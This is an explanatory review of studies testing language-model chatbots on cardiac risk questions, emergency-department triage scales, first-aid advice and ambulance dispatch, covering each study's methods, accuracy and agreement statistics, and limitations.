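# Language models in ambulance triage and heart care: what the evaluations measured and what they left untested

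## What triage and cardiac risk assessment decide, and how chatbots are tested on them

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. In cardiac risk assessment, a narrower task of the same kind, a clinician estimates how likely it is that a patient's symptoms come from the heart, and how likely the patient is to have a heart attack or die in the coming days or weeks. Clinicians do both with incomplete information and little time. Since early 2023, researchers have tested large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and generate written answers, on these tasks. They have most often tested ChatGPT, OpenAI's LLM-based chatbot.

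Many people were already using chatbots for health questions before the test results were in. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026 in which 34% of US adults used chatbots for at least one health purpose, including 25% who wanted to find out what was causing symptoms and 15% who wanted help deciding whether to go to a doctor. A poll published the same month by the health-policy organisation KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. OpenAI announced a dedicated health service in January in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), and in July its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported that more than 300 million people a week had health questions. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analysed 3.4 million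 ChatGPT conversations from a volunteer panel in the United States and found that one in ten was mainly about health. The share peaked at about one in eight around five and six in the morning, when few doctors' offices are open.

### The path of a patient with chest pain

A 61-year-old woman who wakes with a tight feeling across her chest must first decide alone what to do, using what she feels, what she remembers of her medical history, and whatever a search engine or chatbot returns. She needs a disposition, which is advice on what to do next: stay at home, see a doctor, go to hospital or call an ambulance. Nobody sets her a deadline, but delay can be dangerous. Most heart attacks begin when a clot blocks an artery that feeds the heart, and the muscle beyond the clot dies over the following hours. If she is having one and goes back to bed, she may lose part of her heart muscle, or die if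 her heart's rhythm fails while she is far from a defibrillator. If the pain comes from a strained muscle and she calls an ambulance, she loses a morning, and somebody else may wait longer for help.

When someone calls for an ambulance, the dispatch service must decide which one to send and how fast. In the UK, a non-clinician usually makes this decision. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage* (Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues, 2022) describes trained call handlers who work through structured questions. They have only the caller's voice to go on and perhaps a few minutes to decide. The same researchers followed 12,653 adults who rang the Yorkshire ambulance service with suspected COVID-19 in spring 2020. Handlers sent an ambulance to 84% of them. Of the roughly 2,000 who got none, about 70 died or needed organ support within 30 days. About 4,230 callers received an ambulance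 but neither travelled to hospital nor deteriorated. The rates for chest pain will differ, but every dispatch service accepts more wasted journeys to miss fewer emergencies.

The ambulance crew are the first people to see her. They can measure her pulse, blood pressure and oxygen level and record an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity that sometimes clearly shows a blocked artery. Within minutes they decide what to give her and where to take her. If they misread the tracing, they may take her to a hospital that cannot reopen the artery, and she will then have to be transferred to another.

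At the emergency department, a triage nurse decides how long a patient waits. The nurse considers the patient's complaint, appearance, vital signs and some of their history, and usually has only a few minutes for each arrival. Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, give the typical waits at a large Hong Kong hospital: none for the immediate group, about 32 minutes for the urgent group and about 240 minutes for the non-urgent group. At those rates, an urgent patient wrongly classed as non-urgent would wait nearly three and a half hours longer.

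The emergency doctor and the cardiologist assess the patient last, using repeated ECGs, blood tests for troponin (a protein that damaged heart muscle releases) and often a chest-pain score, which adds up points for features such as age and history. If the ECG shows a blocked artery, they must act at once. Otherwise, they may repeat blood tests over several hours before they discharge her, keep her in or thread a catheter into her heart's arteries. They may mistakenly send home a patient who is having a heart attack, or expose one with a healthy heart to a procedure that carries a risk of bleeding.

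More information becomes available at each step, and the early decisions are hard in large part because it is still missing. A test that gives a chatbot the patient's ECG and troponin results covers the cardiologist's decision, but not the one the patient made in her bedroom without those results.

### The Emergency Severity Index

In the United States, the nurse will almost certainly use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale from 1, the most urgent, to 5. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of the country's emergency departments use it. The nurse works through four questions. The first is whether the patient needs an immediate life-saving intervention, which means level 1. The second is whether the presentation is high-risk, which means level 2. For everyone else, the third question is how many kinds of resource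 the nurse predicts the patient will use before leaving the department. Teaching slides from the Texas Tech University Health Sciences Center list the levels: several resources mean level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5. Blood tests, an ECG, a scan and intravenous fluids each count as a resource, but tablets and a tetanus injection do not. The fourth question concerns vital signs, and a dangerous reading can move the patient to a more urgent level.

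Levels 3 to 5 therefore sort stable patients largely by expected workload. A chatbot that confuses level 3 with level 4 may only have mispredicted a blood test, but one that confuses level 2 with level 3 may have missed a heart attack. Patients with chest pain can belong to any of the more urgent levels. An older handbook chapter, *Chapter 3. Introduction to the Emergency Severity Index*, notes that some are very stable and do not meet the criteria for level 1, even though they may need an ECG, and contrasts them with patients who are pale, sweating or struggling to breathe. The 61-year-old woman would ordinarily get level 2 if she is stable and her story suggests a heart attack. ESI sets no waiting time for that level, whereas the Hong Kong scale's five categories have targets of 0, 10, 30, 120 and 180 minutes.

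Under-triage means rating a patient as less urgent than the reference standard does, which is the answer a study treats as correct. It delays treatment for conditions such as sepsis and heart attack, in which delay raises the risk of death. Over-triage, the opposite error, delays care for other patients, even though it looks cautious. A bed and a nurse assigned to someone with a sore throat are unavailable to the next arrival, and crowded departments have worse outcomes.

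Nurses often under-triage or over-triage patients. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, examined 5.3 million adult visits to 21 Californian emergency departments between 2016 and 2020. Doctors and nurses agreed which drugs, procedures and events mark critical illness, and a program compared each patient's assigned level with what later happened. By this standard, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of patients and over-triaged 28.9%. Of the patients who later needed critical interventions, 66% had received level 1 or 2. Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients. The standard is harsh because it uses hindsight, and some patients got worse after the nurse had seen them. Sax and colleagues judge that about two-thirds of the under-triaged cases may have mattered less clinically. The departments also used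 version 4 of the scale, which a fifth version has since replaced. Still, because nurses sometimes assign the wrong level, a chatbot that disagrees with the recorded level has not necessarily made a mistake.

Wong and Wong point out that there is no universally accepted standard of true urgency, so researchers choose between imperfect substitutes. Sax and colleagues cite a systematic review in which more than three-quarters of the studies relied on expert opinion, based on patient records or simulated cases. Experts differ in their judgments. Later events, such as admission to intensive care, are more objective, but they are unknown at triage, and good treatment prevents some of them.

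### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Suppose a panel of experts and a model each sort the same 100 patients into three groups. The numbers are invented.

| | Panel: immediate | Panel: urgent | Panel: non-urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model: immediate** | 8 | 6 | 2 | 16 |
| **Model: urgent** | 1 | 21 | 12 | 34 |
| **Model: non-urgent** | 1 | 3 | 46 | 50 |
| **Total** | 10 | 30 | 60 | 100 |

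The two agree on the diagonal, for 75 patients. The model under-triages the 5 patients below it and over-triages the 20 above it. Treat "immediate" as an alarm and three measures follow:

- Sensitivity = emergencies flagged ÷ all emergencies = 8 ÷ 10 = 80%.
- Specificity = non-emergencies left unflagged ÷ all non-emergencies = 82 ÷ 90 = 91%.
- Positive predictive value = true alarms ÷ all alarms = 8 ÷ 16 = 50%.

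Positive predictive value depends heavily on who is in the sample. If the same model assesses 1,000 people of whom only 10 have an emergency, as might happen among users of a public chatbot, it still flags 8 of the 10, but it also flags about 88 of the other 990. Its positive predictive value falls to 8 ÷ 96, or 8%. The Yorkshire call handlers had a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 17% and a positive predictive value of 12.5%. Reporting only the sensitivity would make them look better than they were, and reporting only the positive predictive value would make them look useless.

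These measures need a yes-or-no question. For a scale with several levels, researchers often use weighted kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. In the quadratic version the penalty is the square of the distance between the two ratings:

κ = 1 − (Σ w × observed count) ÷ (Σ w × count expected by chance), where w = (level by rater A − level by rater B)²

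In the table, 22 patients are one level off the diagonal and add 1 penalty point each, and 3 are two levels off and add 4 each, for a total of 34. The count expected by chance in any cell is its row total times its column total, divided by 100. For patients rated immediate by the model and non-urgent by the panel, that is 16 × 60 ÷ 100 = 9.6. Applying the same penalties to the expected counts gives a total of 102, so κ = 1 − 34 ÷ 102 = 0.67. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

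Kappa and plain accuracy can differ widely for the same system. Wong and Wong tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, without added reference material, on 236 real triage notes. It matched the nurses' consensus exactly in only 54% of cases, yet its quadratic weighted kappa was 0.80, which typically happens when most errors are off by one level. The two senior nurses who rated the notes reached 0.89 with each other, which gives a rough ceiling. A more serious defect for triage is that kappa ignores the direction of an error. The invented model receives the same 4-point penalty for the emergency it put in the non-urgent queue as for each non-urgent patient it rushed to the front. Wong and Wong therefore added an index of harm, whose weights are an explicit value judgement: 5 points for a life-threatening case in the non-urgent queue, 2 for a serious but less extreme one, and 1 for a mild case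 placed too high.

### Why the same question can get two answers

An LLM handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the conversation so far, and the software selects one, appends it and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The software usually selects at random, weighted by these probabilities, so two runs of one prompt can diverge at an early word. Later words build on earlier ones, so an answer that begins by calling the pain muscular will tend to keep treating it as muscular. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the selection. At zero, the software takes the most likely token each time, though small numerical differences in the computation can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. Wong and Wong set the temperature to zero and ran every case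 five times, and accuracy still varied between runs, with a standard deviation equal to about two patients in 236. A study that runs each question only once cannot show whether an error is consistent or due to chance. Users of a chat product generally cannot set the temperature, and the company may replace the underlying model from one month to the next without changing the product's name.

### Kinds of evaluation, from furthest to closest to care

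Opinion papers are the furthest removed from patients. In them, clinicians argue from experience about what a chatbot might do well or badly, sometimes with a few sample exchanges. An opinion paper can identify a danger worth testing, but it doesn't provide an error rate. Question-list studies are one step closer to patients. Researchers put a set of medical questions to the model, and doctors grade the replies. The grades measure how often doctors approve of the content, but because no patient takes part, they can't show whether a frightened reader would understand the reply or act on it.

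A vignette is a short written case composed for a test. Researchers can change the patient's sex or one laboratory result, hold everything else constant and see whether the answer changes, which no study of real patients allows. They can also include as many rare emergencies as they like. The drawback is that a clinician has already picked out the facts that matter and put them in order. Many vignette tests also make the model choose from fixed options, so it cannot ask questions. According to Advisory Board's *How much can you trust an AI chatbot for triage?*, an OpenAI spokesperson raised a related objection to a vignette test of ChatGPT Health, saying that the company designed the product for follow-up questions and not for a single reply to a scenario. The objection is fair, but researchers would still need to measure whether conversation improves the advice.

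Tests on past records use untidy notes about real patients, often with a known outcome. But a nurse has already examined the patient and chosen what to write down, so the model starts from a trained person's observations. The model also gives its answer after the event, so researchers can count the cases in which it would have assigned a different level but have to guess how staff would have responded.

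Simulations test how people use a chatbot's answers. Volunteers act out a medical scenario with the chatbot, or doctors work through test cases with its help. Researchers can then see which symptoms users leave out and whether they follow good advice. Simulations lack the pain, fear and consequences of a real case. These are present in supervised use with patients, where a clinician checks the system's output before anyone acts on it. Such a study can record how often the clinician steps in and how long the checking takes. Because the clinician is there to intercept dangerous errors, the results give little direct evidence of what would happen without supervision.

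A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to care with or without the tool, so that any difference in treatment times, admissions or deaths beyond what chance would produce can be attributed to the tool. John Mafi, a primary care physician at UCLA Health quoted by Advisory Board, wants such a trial before any company releases a chatbot for decisions this serious. Researchers can also randomise volunteers in a simulation, but that trial measures simulated decisions rather than actual care. The larger obstacle is recruiting enough patients. If 2% of patients in ordinary care suffered a serious missed diagnosis and a tool halved that rate, a trial would need roughly 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company might well have withdrawn the model by the time the trial had recruited them.

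## Heart-disease questions put to ChatGPT and Bing in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within a month cardiologists were testing it on questions their patients ask. Three tests over the next six months used increasingly urgent questions: general ones about prevention, then queries from patients and family doctors in Amsterdam, then a request for help with a heart attack. Scores fell across the three tests, partly because the questions got harder and partly because the researchers marked the answers more strictly.

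### Twenty-five questions about prevention

Cardiologists at the Cleveland Clinic and Stanford University tested ChatGPT on heart-disease prevention in *Appropriateness of Cardiovascular Disease Prevention Recommendations* (Sarraju, Bruemmer and colleagues, 2023). They wrote 25 questions based on guideline topics and their experience in the clinic. Some were broad, such as "What is the best diet for the heart?" Others were about particular drugs or test results, including coronary calcium scores (a scan measurement of hardened deposits in the heart's arteries) of 0, 100 and 400. In December 2022, the researchers typed each question into ChatGPT three times, collecting 75 answers.

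Three clinicians who specialise in prevention divided the marking, and one clinician marked each set of three answers. They relied on their own judgement, roughly asking whether the answers resembled what they would have recommended. They failed a set as "inappropriate" if any of its answers contained inappropriate information, and could also mark it "unreliable" if the answers contradicted each other.

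The clinicians graded every set of answers for two imagined uses: as text on a website for patients, such as a hospital's information pages, and as a draft reply to a patient's electronic message, which a clinician would review. The second use is much safer because the reviewer can check the draft against the patient's record and correct it. Yet the grades for the two uses were identical on all 25 questions, so the clinicians seem to have judged the wording itself and given little weight to who would read it.

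They passed 21 of the 25 sets (84%), failed four as inappropriate and called none unreliable. In one of the four failed sets, only one of the three answers was at fault, but the clinician still graded the set "inappropriate", so the absence of unreliable sets doesn't mean that ChatGPT's answers were always consistent. Of the 75 individual answers, 10 were faulty.

Twenty-five questions are few, and the true pass rate could lie some way from 84%. The exact 95% interval comes from the binomial formula, in which p is the true pass rate:

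P(k passes in 25) = [25! ÷ (k! × (25 − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁻ᵏ

The lower limit, about 64%, is the value of p at which 21 or more passes would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper limit, about 95%, is the value at which 21 or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time. The result is therefore almost as consistent with a chatbot that fails one question in three as with one that fails one in twenty. Even this range is optimistic, because it assumes that the questions were a random draw from everything patients ask and that every grade was correct. Having a second specialist grade each set would at least have shown how often two specialists disagree.

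### The four failed answers

Two of the failures were answers to questions about how much to exercise and whether to choose cardiovascular training or weights. ChatGPT firmly recommended both. That is ordinary public-health advice for most adults, and another grader might have passed it. But heavy lifting sharply raises blood pressure, which could tear the aorta of someone in whom it is already bulging and weakened. Ashish Sarraju, the lead author, explained in Cleveland Clinic's *ChatGPT Performs 'Better Than Expected' in Responding to Basic Cardiology Queries* that exercise counselling is highly individual and that a model trained on general public information can't provide it.

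The third failed question was what an LDL cholesterol of 200 mg/dL means. LDL is the form of cholesterol that builds up in artery walls, and a level that high raises the possibility of familial hypercholesterolaemia, an inherited disorder that can cause heart attacks in early middle age. ChatGPT's answer did not mention the disorder. A 35-year-old with the disorder who read the answer might change her diet and wait, while her arteries continued to narrow. Her siblings and children, who each have about a 50% chance of carrying the same gene, would not know to get tested.

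The remaining failure was about inclisiran, a cholesterol-lowering injection, which ChatGPT suggested was not commercially available. US regulators had approved it in December 2021. According to a systematic review by Gendler (2026), in *Large Language Models in Cardiology*, the training data for the model ChatGPT then used ended in September 2021. A patient who believed the answer might not ask about the drug, or might doubt a doctor who had just offered it. That would usually only delay treatment, since the doctor could correct the mistake at the next appointment.

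A score of 84% gives the inclisiran error and the exercise error the same weight. In an interview, Cardiovascular Business' *ChatGPT and cardiology*, Sarraju said that for an individual patient "one mistake could be life threatening". Omissions are harder for a patient to catch than false statements. Someone can look up whether inclisiran is on sale, but a reader who has never heard of familial hypercholesterolaemia cannot notice that it is missing. A clinician reviewing the same text as a draft would probably notice the omission.

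### A published objection, and the reply

In July 2023 JAMA, which had published the test, printed a critical letter from two doctors, George Gellert and Jakub Jaszczak. They argued that language models were unsuitable for supporting clinical decisions without human supervision, mainly because the models could not cite reliable sources, which in their view made it impossible to judge whether an answer was valid. They added that the models learn from uncurated text and so tend to reproduce and amplify gender and racial bias. They recommended "symbolic AI" as a better foundation, meaning systems that reason from explicit rules and facts, which physicians build and check against trusted evidence.

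Both men signed as members of the medical advisory board of Infermedica, a company that sells symptom checkers, and in their letter they praised the physician-built approach that such products use. The journal's disclosure line for them reads "None reported", although their affiliations are printed beside it. Their interest doesn't make the argument wrong, but they gave no error rates for symbolic systems to compare with ChatGPT's 84%. They also overstated the problem with sources. Sarraju and colleagues had just assessed the answers by having specialists read them, which is possible with or without references. The complaint is fair for ordinary patients, who have no specialist at hand.

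In their reply, Sarraju, Fatima Rodriguez and Luke Laffin conceded most of the points. They agreed that medical use would need close oversight by clinicians and regulators, and said the errors they had found on inclisiran and high LDL could have critical consequences. They asked for clinical trials and cited a randomised trial of AI in heart ultrasound as a model. They did not respond to the comparison with symbolic AI.

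Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave poor advice on heart attacks in spring 2023 even though it already linked to web pages, which weakens the idea that references would solve the problem.

### Quiz questions, patients' questions and doctors' questions

Ralf Harskamp and Lukas de Clercq, of Amsterdam UMC, tested ChatGPT on three levels of difficulty. They took 50 multiple-choice questions from online quizzes for medical professionals, ten on each of five topics. They also drew 20 cases at random from a community health centre in Amsterdam. All involved possible heart symptoms, such as chest pain, breathlessness or palpitations, or the management of a common heart condition. In ten cases, a patient asked a family doctor for advice, for instance whether a symptom was a reason for concern. In the other ten, the family doctor consulted a cardiologist or another doctor with expertise in heart disease.

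For the cases, the correct answer was the advice the doctor or consulted expert had given, together with what later happened to the patient. The two researchers also checked it against guidelines. This is a stronger standard than one clinician's opinion of a paragraph. But to protect privacy, they changed details such as age, sex and other illnesses, so the case ChatGPT read was not exactly the one whose outcome they knew.

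They ran the test on the January 2023 version and again on the September 2023 version. The intervals are exact, calculated the same way as those for the prevention questions.

| Task | January version | September version | 95% interval, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz questions | 37 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 81% to 98% |
| Patients asking a doctor | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| Doctors asking an expert | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

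The January version made one major error on a patient's question when it suggested thrombolytics, which dissolve clots, as long-term protection after a heart attack. Hospital staff use these drugs during an attack, when the benefit can justify the risk of bleeding, but they should not be part of treatment afterwards. In September, ChatGPT did not fully answer three of the doctors' questions. One answer was a partial match, one was inconclusive and one was wrong.

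The model may have done better on patients' questions than on doctors' because many patients' questions have a standard answer that appears often in training text. A family doctor who writes to a cardiologist usually knows the standard answer already and wants to know whether it holds for a particular patient. With ten cases in each group, however, the gap of 10 to 7 could easily have arisen by chance, and so could the rise from 5 to 7 on the doctors' questions. Only the improvement on the quiz is statistically clear. The quizzes were public and the second run reused them, so the newer version may have been trained on some of them.

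In MedPage Today's *ChatGPT Not So Great at Solving Complex Cardiology Cases*, De Clercq noted that he and Harskamp had given the model no context and suggested that it might do better if given the current guidelines. Other researchers later tried this with advice on diet.

### "Heart attack what to do"

For *Dataset of analysis of the new Bing chatbot's advice* (2024), Alexei Birkun and Adhish Gautam tested a more urgent question than those of the Amsterdam patients. From 10 to 12 May 2023, they entered "heart attack what to do" into Bing's chatbot in English, using its "More Precise" setting, 20 times for each of three search locations: Banjul in the Gambia, Delhi and Washington DC. They scored each answer against a checklist based on the 2020 first-aid guidelines of the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies, marking every item as fully met, partly met or absent.

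| | Gambia | India | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that fully met a checklist item, average over items | 8.6% | 7.3% | 16.8% |
| Answers with extra advice that conflicted with the guidelines | 5 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| US school grade needed to read the answer | 12th | 10th | 12th |

So even for Washington, a typical item was complete in only three or four answers out of 20. Every answer contained some first-aid guidance, but many left out steps that could save a life. Bing's answers often left out the advice to stop all physical activity, which lowers the heart's need for oxygen, or to take angina medicine. They also often left out the advice to begin cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if the person became unresponsive and was not breathing normally. At that point the heart has probably stopped pumping, and the chance of survival drops with each minute without chest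 compressions.

Ferreira Santos, Ladeiras-Lopes and colleagues (2025), in *Applications of large language models in cardiovascular disease*, describe further faults in the same answers. Some did not tell the user to call an ambulance, some gave the wrong emergency number, and some advised opening the windows. On the related question of CPR, The Independent quoted a Microsoft spokesperson as saying that Bing would first direct people to call 911. That is the correct number in Washington, but the Gambia and India use different ones.

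The low percentages overstate the danger somewhat. Birkun and Gautam wrote the checklist and did the scoring themselves, and answers that only partly met an item did not count towards the percentages in the table. A reply that only told the user to call an ambulance and give aspirin would have scored badly but might still have saved the patient. Omitting the advice to call an ambulance is more serious, because almost everything else that can help a heart-attack patient depends on that call.

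Three months earlier, a Spanish group had tested the same chatbot and reached nearly the opposite verdict. In that test, summarised by Ferreira Santos and colleagues, researchers played 14 patients with cardiovascular problems, including chest pain, and talked freely with Bing. Two cardiologists judged the final advice appropriate and safe in all 14 cases, but found the questioning adequate in only ten. The Spanish researchers let the chatbot ask for details and then assessed its overall conclusion. Birkun and Gautam gave it only five words, as someone whose husband has just collapsed is more likely to do, and marked each missing step.

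Other researchers found the same weakness. In one test in Gendler's review, two versions of ChatGPT identified the problem in 94% of responses about emergencies involving children, but advised calling the emergency services in only 12 of 22 cases. *Accuracy of Prospective Assessments of 4 Large Language Model Chatbot Responses*, a comparison of chatbots on emergency questions, counts some omissions as dangerous actions, such as leaving out the pulse check when telling a bystander to start CPR on someone with chest pain.

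Birkun (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence as a source of advice on resuscitation*, later gathered 19 such studies of first-aid advice and found evidence of flaws in 17, with incomplete instructions in 11 and inaccurate ones in 11. These figures count studies with any flawed advice, so they do not show how often a given answer is wrong. Birkun had led four of the 19 studies himself.

### How cardiology tests have changed since

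Cardiology researchers kept using question lists for some time. Ferreira Santos and colleagues searched the literature in October 2024 and found 35 studies of language models in cardiovascular disease and its risk factors. Thirty-two evaluated ChatGPT, and about two-thirds mainly tested how well a model answered patients' common questions. The reviewers rated 30 of the 35 at high risk of bias, including the JAMA and Bing tests.

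Gendler's review, published in JMIR Cardio in 2026, also has 35 studies, but it sorts them by task and shows uneven results. GPT-4 read 36 of 40 written descriptions of electrocardiograms correctly, more than the emergency doctors or cardiologists in the same comparison. It answered only about half of the board-style questions about heart ultrasound correctly. None of the studies involved real patients, and in many the researchers made up the questions and ran them once. The review's search ended in April 2024, so the models it covers are now several generations old.

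Its summary also misreports the Bing test. It states that Bing omitted key first-aid steps in 25% to 45% of cases, but those percentages are the share of answers that added advice conflicting with the guidelines. Incomplete steps were much more common, so the summary makes Bing look better than it was.

*Evaluating Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation Enhancement* (Parameswaran, 2025) compares chatbots' advice on diet and heart disease. It has the same basic design as the JAMA test but fixes several of its weaknesses. The researchers asked 30 questions three times each, had three experts review the answers, and scored potential harm separately. They compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, the search-based chatbot Perplexity and Meta's Llama 3 with a version of Llama 3 that could draw on the American Heart Association's dietary guidance. For each question, software found the five most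 relevant passages and added them to the prompt. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, puts De Clercq's suggestion into practice.

With the guidance, Llama 3's average score for appropriateness rose from 0.48 to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, while GPT-4o scored 0.55. The reviewers found no harmful answers from the assisted model, compared with harm scores of 0.53 for Llama 3 alone and 0.26 for GPT-4o, though the difference between the assisted model and GPT-4o could be due to chance. The test also defined harm broadly. A firm recommendation of one egg a day counted as harmful because it might be wrong for someone with high cholesterol. The assisted model had an advantage in one category, adherence to the guidelines, because the researchers awarded points for citing the documents they had given it.

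References were a poor guide to answer quality. Perplexity cited eight pages from Yelp, a site for restaurant and shop reviews, in an answer about high-protein snacks. Even the assisted model linked to some pages that did not exist. The daily sodium limit Perplexity gave also changed when the researchers repeated the question, from 1,500 milligrams to 2,000 and then 2,300.

GPT-4o, a much newer model than the one in the JAMA test, gave three appropriate answers to at most 8 of the 30 questions, compared with 21 of 25 for the older model under a similar rule. This is unlikely to mean that the newer model was worse at medicine, because the diet reviewers took clarity, tone and completeness into account, and a set of answers failed if any of the three reviewers objected. The percentage of "appropriate" answers therefore can't be compared between studies, or used to track progress, unless the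 questions and marking stay the same. More recent work, such as *CardioBench* (2026), has used test material from real-world clinical data.

### What "appropriate" leaves out

One of the questions ChatGPT passed in the JAMA test was "Should I take aspirin to prevent heart disease?" A woman who once had a bleeding stomach ulcer needs a different answer from a man who had a stent fitted last year, but the question included no medical history. A careful general answer can mention both cases and recommend talking to a doctor. A specialist grading that answer can approve every sentence because the test doesn't specify a patient for whom it could be wrong.

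Two tests on high blood pressure, both in Gendler's review, suggest how much this matters. Japanese researchers judged GPT-4's answers appropriate for 17 of 20 common questions. Another group gave the same model details of 40 real patients at a rural clinic, and its medication recommendations conflicted with a cardiologist's in 38 cases. The second test treated that one cardiologist's judgment as correct and gave the model limited information, so the true gap may be smaller. Still, the model's general knowledge of the disease did not carry over into decisions about particular patients. A doctor would ask for the missing history, and Google later built a research system, AMIE, to ask such questions.

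Specialists are also poor stand-ins for the people who will read the answer. In one comparison on chest pain, doctors rated GPT-4's explanations about as highly as those on hospital websites, but the chatbot's text required an 11th-grade reading level and the hospitals' a 7th-grade one. Retrieval made the diet answers harder too, at grade 11 compared with about 9 for the unassisted models, because the guidelines use technical language. These grades come from a formula based on the length of words and sentences:

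grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The readability formula can flag difficult text, but it doesn't measure whether readers understand the advice correctly. "Rest and see if it passes" scores as very easy, yet one reader will wait five minutes and another until morning. Researchers would have to ask patients what they took the advice to mean, and Parameswaran lists the lack of such testing among the limitations of the diet comparison.

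People may understand an instruction and still not follow it. A man with chest pain may read that he should call an ambulance and decide to drive himself instead, or ask the chatbot again in the hope of a milder answer. He may also follow bad advice because the rest of the reply was sensible. None of the three tests from 2023 had participants who could do any of these things. Later experiments with members of the public directly measured how people acted on a chatbot's advice.

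## ChatGPT ranking ambulance requests and reading paramedics' reports

Some early writing on chatbots in ambulance work contains no tests. In a short commentary, *Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Emergency Medical Services*, Ventura and Denton (2023) suggested that paramedics could consult a chatbot about treatment guidelines and ask it for help with triage at the scene. They also thought it could help crews write patient records, simulate rare emergencies for training and tutor students. The commentary has no sample of cases, reference standard or error rate.

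The commentary's one illustration is a fictional 47-year-old woman whose heart is beating too slowly. GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time, recommended 0.5 mg of atropine, a drug that speeds up the heart. Ventura and Denton point out that the American Heart Association has recommended 1 mg since 2020. They call this a rather small error but judge such tools far from ready for clinical care. They also misreport the one error rate they quote, writing that 18% of ChatGPT's answers about preventing heart disease were inappropriate "for a specific patient". Sarraju and colleagues' graders failed 16% of the sets of answers, and the questions did not describe a specific patient.

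### Parents describing a sick child

In *ChatGPT, Can You Help Me Save My Child's Life?* (2023), Bushuven, Bentele and colleagues tested the advice a parent might get before an ambulance arrives. Five emergency physicians prepared 22 vignettes in the words of a parent or bystander. Twenty follow the core scenarios of an American Heart Association course on children's emergencies and end by asking for the diagnosis and what the parent can do. The other two concern adults in cardiac arrest. In March and April 2023, the researchers gave each vignette three times to GPT-3.5 and three times to the newer GPT-4, for a total of 132 answers.

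The models named the correct diagnosis in 124 answers (94%), but they advised calling an ambulance in only 94 (71%) and gave correct first-aid advice in 83 (63%). Gendler's review applies a stricter measure to the same test, counting only the 12 of 22 cases in which all six answers gave correct advice about calling for help. Every answer recommended contacting a medical professional, so the models' errors were mostly about urgency.

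In one vignette, a five-month-old baby has been vomiting all day, cannot drink, and is lethargic and breathing fast. All six answers recognised dehydration or shock, but none correctly told the parent to call an ambulance. In another, a boy who had COVID a few weeks earlier has an irregular heartbeat and swelling legs, and coughs up pink fluid, which are signs of a failing heart and fluid in the lungs. Again, all six answers identified the problem, but none gave correct advice on calling for help. GPT-4 was not reliably safer than GPT-3.5. For croup, asthma and bronchiolitis, GPT-4 gave correct advice on calling for help in one run out of three, while GPT-3.5 did so in all three.

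The high score for diagnosis may partly reflect the physicians' choice of words. The croup vignette mentioned a cough like a dog's bark, the textbook description. When the researchers removed such clues, the models identified croup only half the time. The marking is also inconsistent in the case of a boy who has cut his wrist, is spurting blood with every heartbeat and no longer responds. The researchers name a tourniquet as first aid in their description of the case, but their answer key lists it as advice the model should not give. This seems to explain one of the three cases in which they faulted the models for recommending techniques meant for professionals.

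Bushuven and colleagues conclude that the models may do better than humans in certain emergencies. They had no human comparison group and relied on earlier studies of telephone-triage nurses and general practitioners, some of which found a sensitivity or specificity below 60%. Those nurses and doctors had to pick out the emergencies among calls that included many minor complaints, whereas nearly all the vignettes given to the models were emergencies. A program that always replied "call an ambulance" would have scored almost full marks for advising a call for help. The test therefore measured very little about over-triage, the error that the Yorkshire call handlers made most often.

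### Choosing one patient out of four

In *Use of a large language model (LLM) for ambulance dispatch and triage*, Shekhar, Kimbrell and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to decide who should get the only available ambulance when several people are waiting. They sorted 392 real ambulance requests from a large US city into 98 groups of four, and the model chose which patient in each group should have priority. A panel of experienced critical care paramedics voted on the same groups.

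| Panel's vote | Groups | Model agreed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 48 | 45 | 93.8% |
| Split | 50 | 30 | 60.0% |
| All groups | 98 | 75 | 76.5% |

Random guessing would produce about 25% agreement, so the model used the information in the requests. The groups with a unanimous vote were probably easy, with one patient obviously sicker than the rest. Even for those groups, the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 83% to 99%. The 60% agreement for split votes is harder to interpret because some of the paramedics also disagreed with the panel's choice in those groups.

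The model may have received very little information about each call. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a review of dispatch research, list its input as a "structured ambulance request type", which is less than a written summary. If so, someone had already put each call into a category such as chest pain or a fall, and the model did not have to handle the difficulties of a live call. Finding the right category is much of the work on a live call. The caller may be shouting, may not know the address, or may say that a man is breathing normally when he is only gasping. Lee and colleagues describe a Danish analysis of software that detects cardiac arrest on emergency calls. The arrests that the software missed often involved misleading descriptions, reports of normal breathing or a language barrier.

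Ranking also differs from ordinary dispatch because one of the four patients has to come first, even if all four have trivial complaints or all four are dying. That is closer to disaster triage, in which patients outnumber crews. A dispatcher normally judges each call as it arrives, without knowing what the next one will be, and can often send several ambulances. The best choice also depends on where the crews are. Because the researchers scored only the first choice, a model could put a cardiac arrest first and a stroke last, behind a sprained ankle, and still get full marks.

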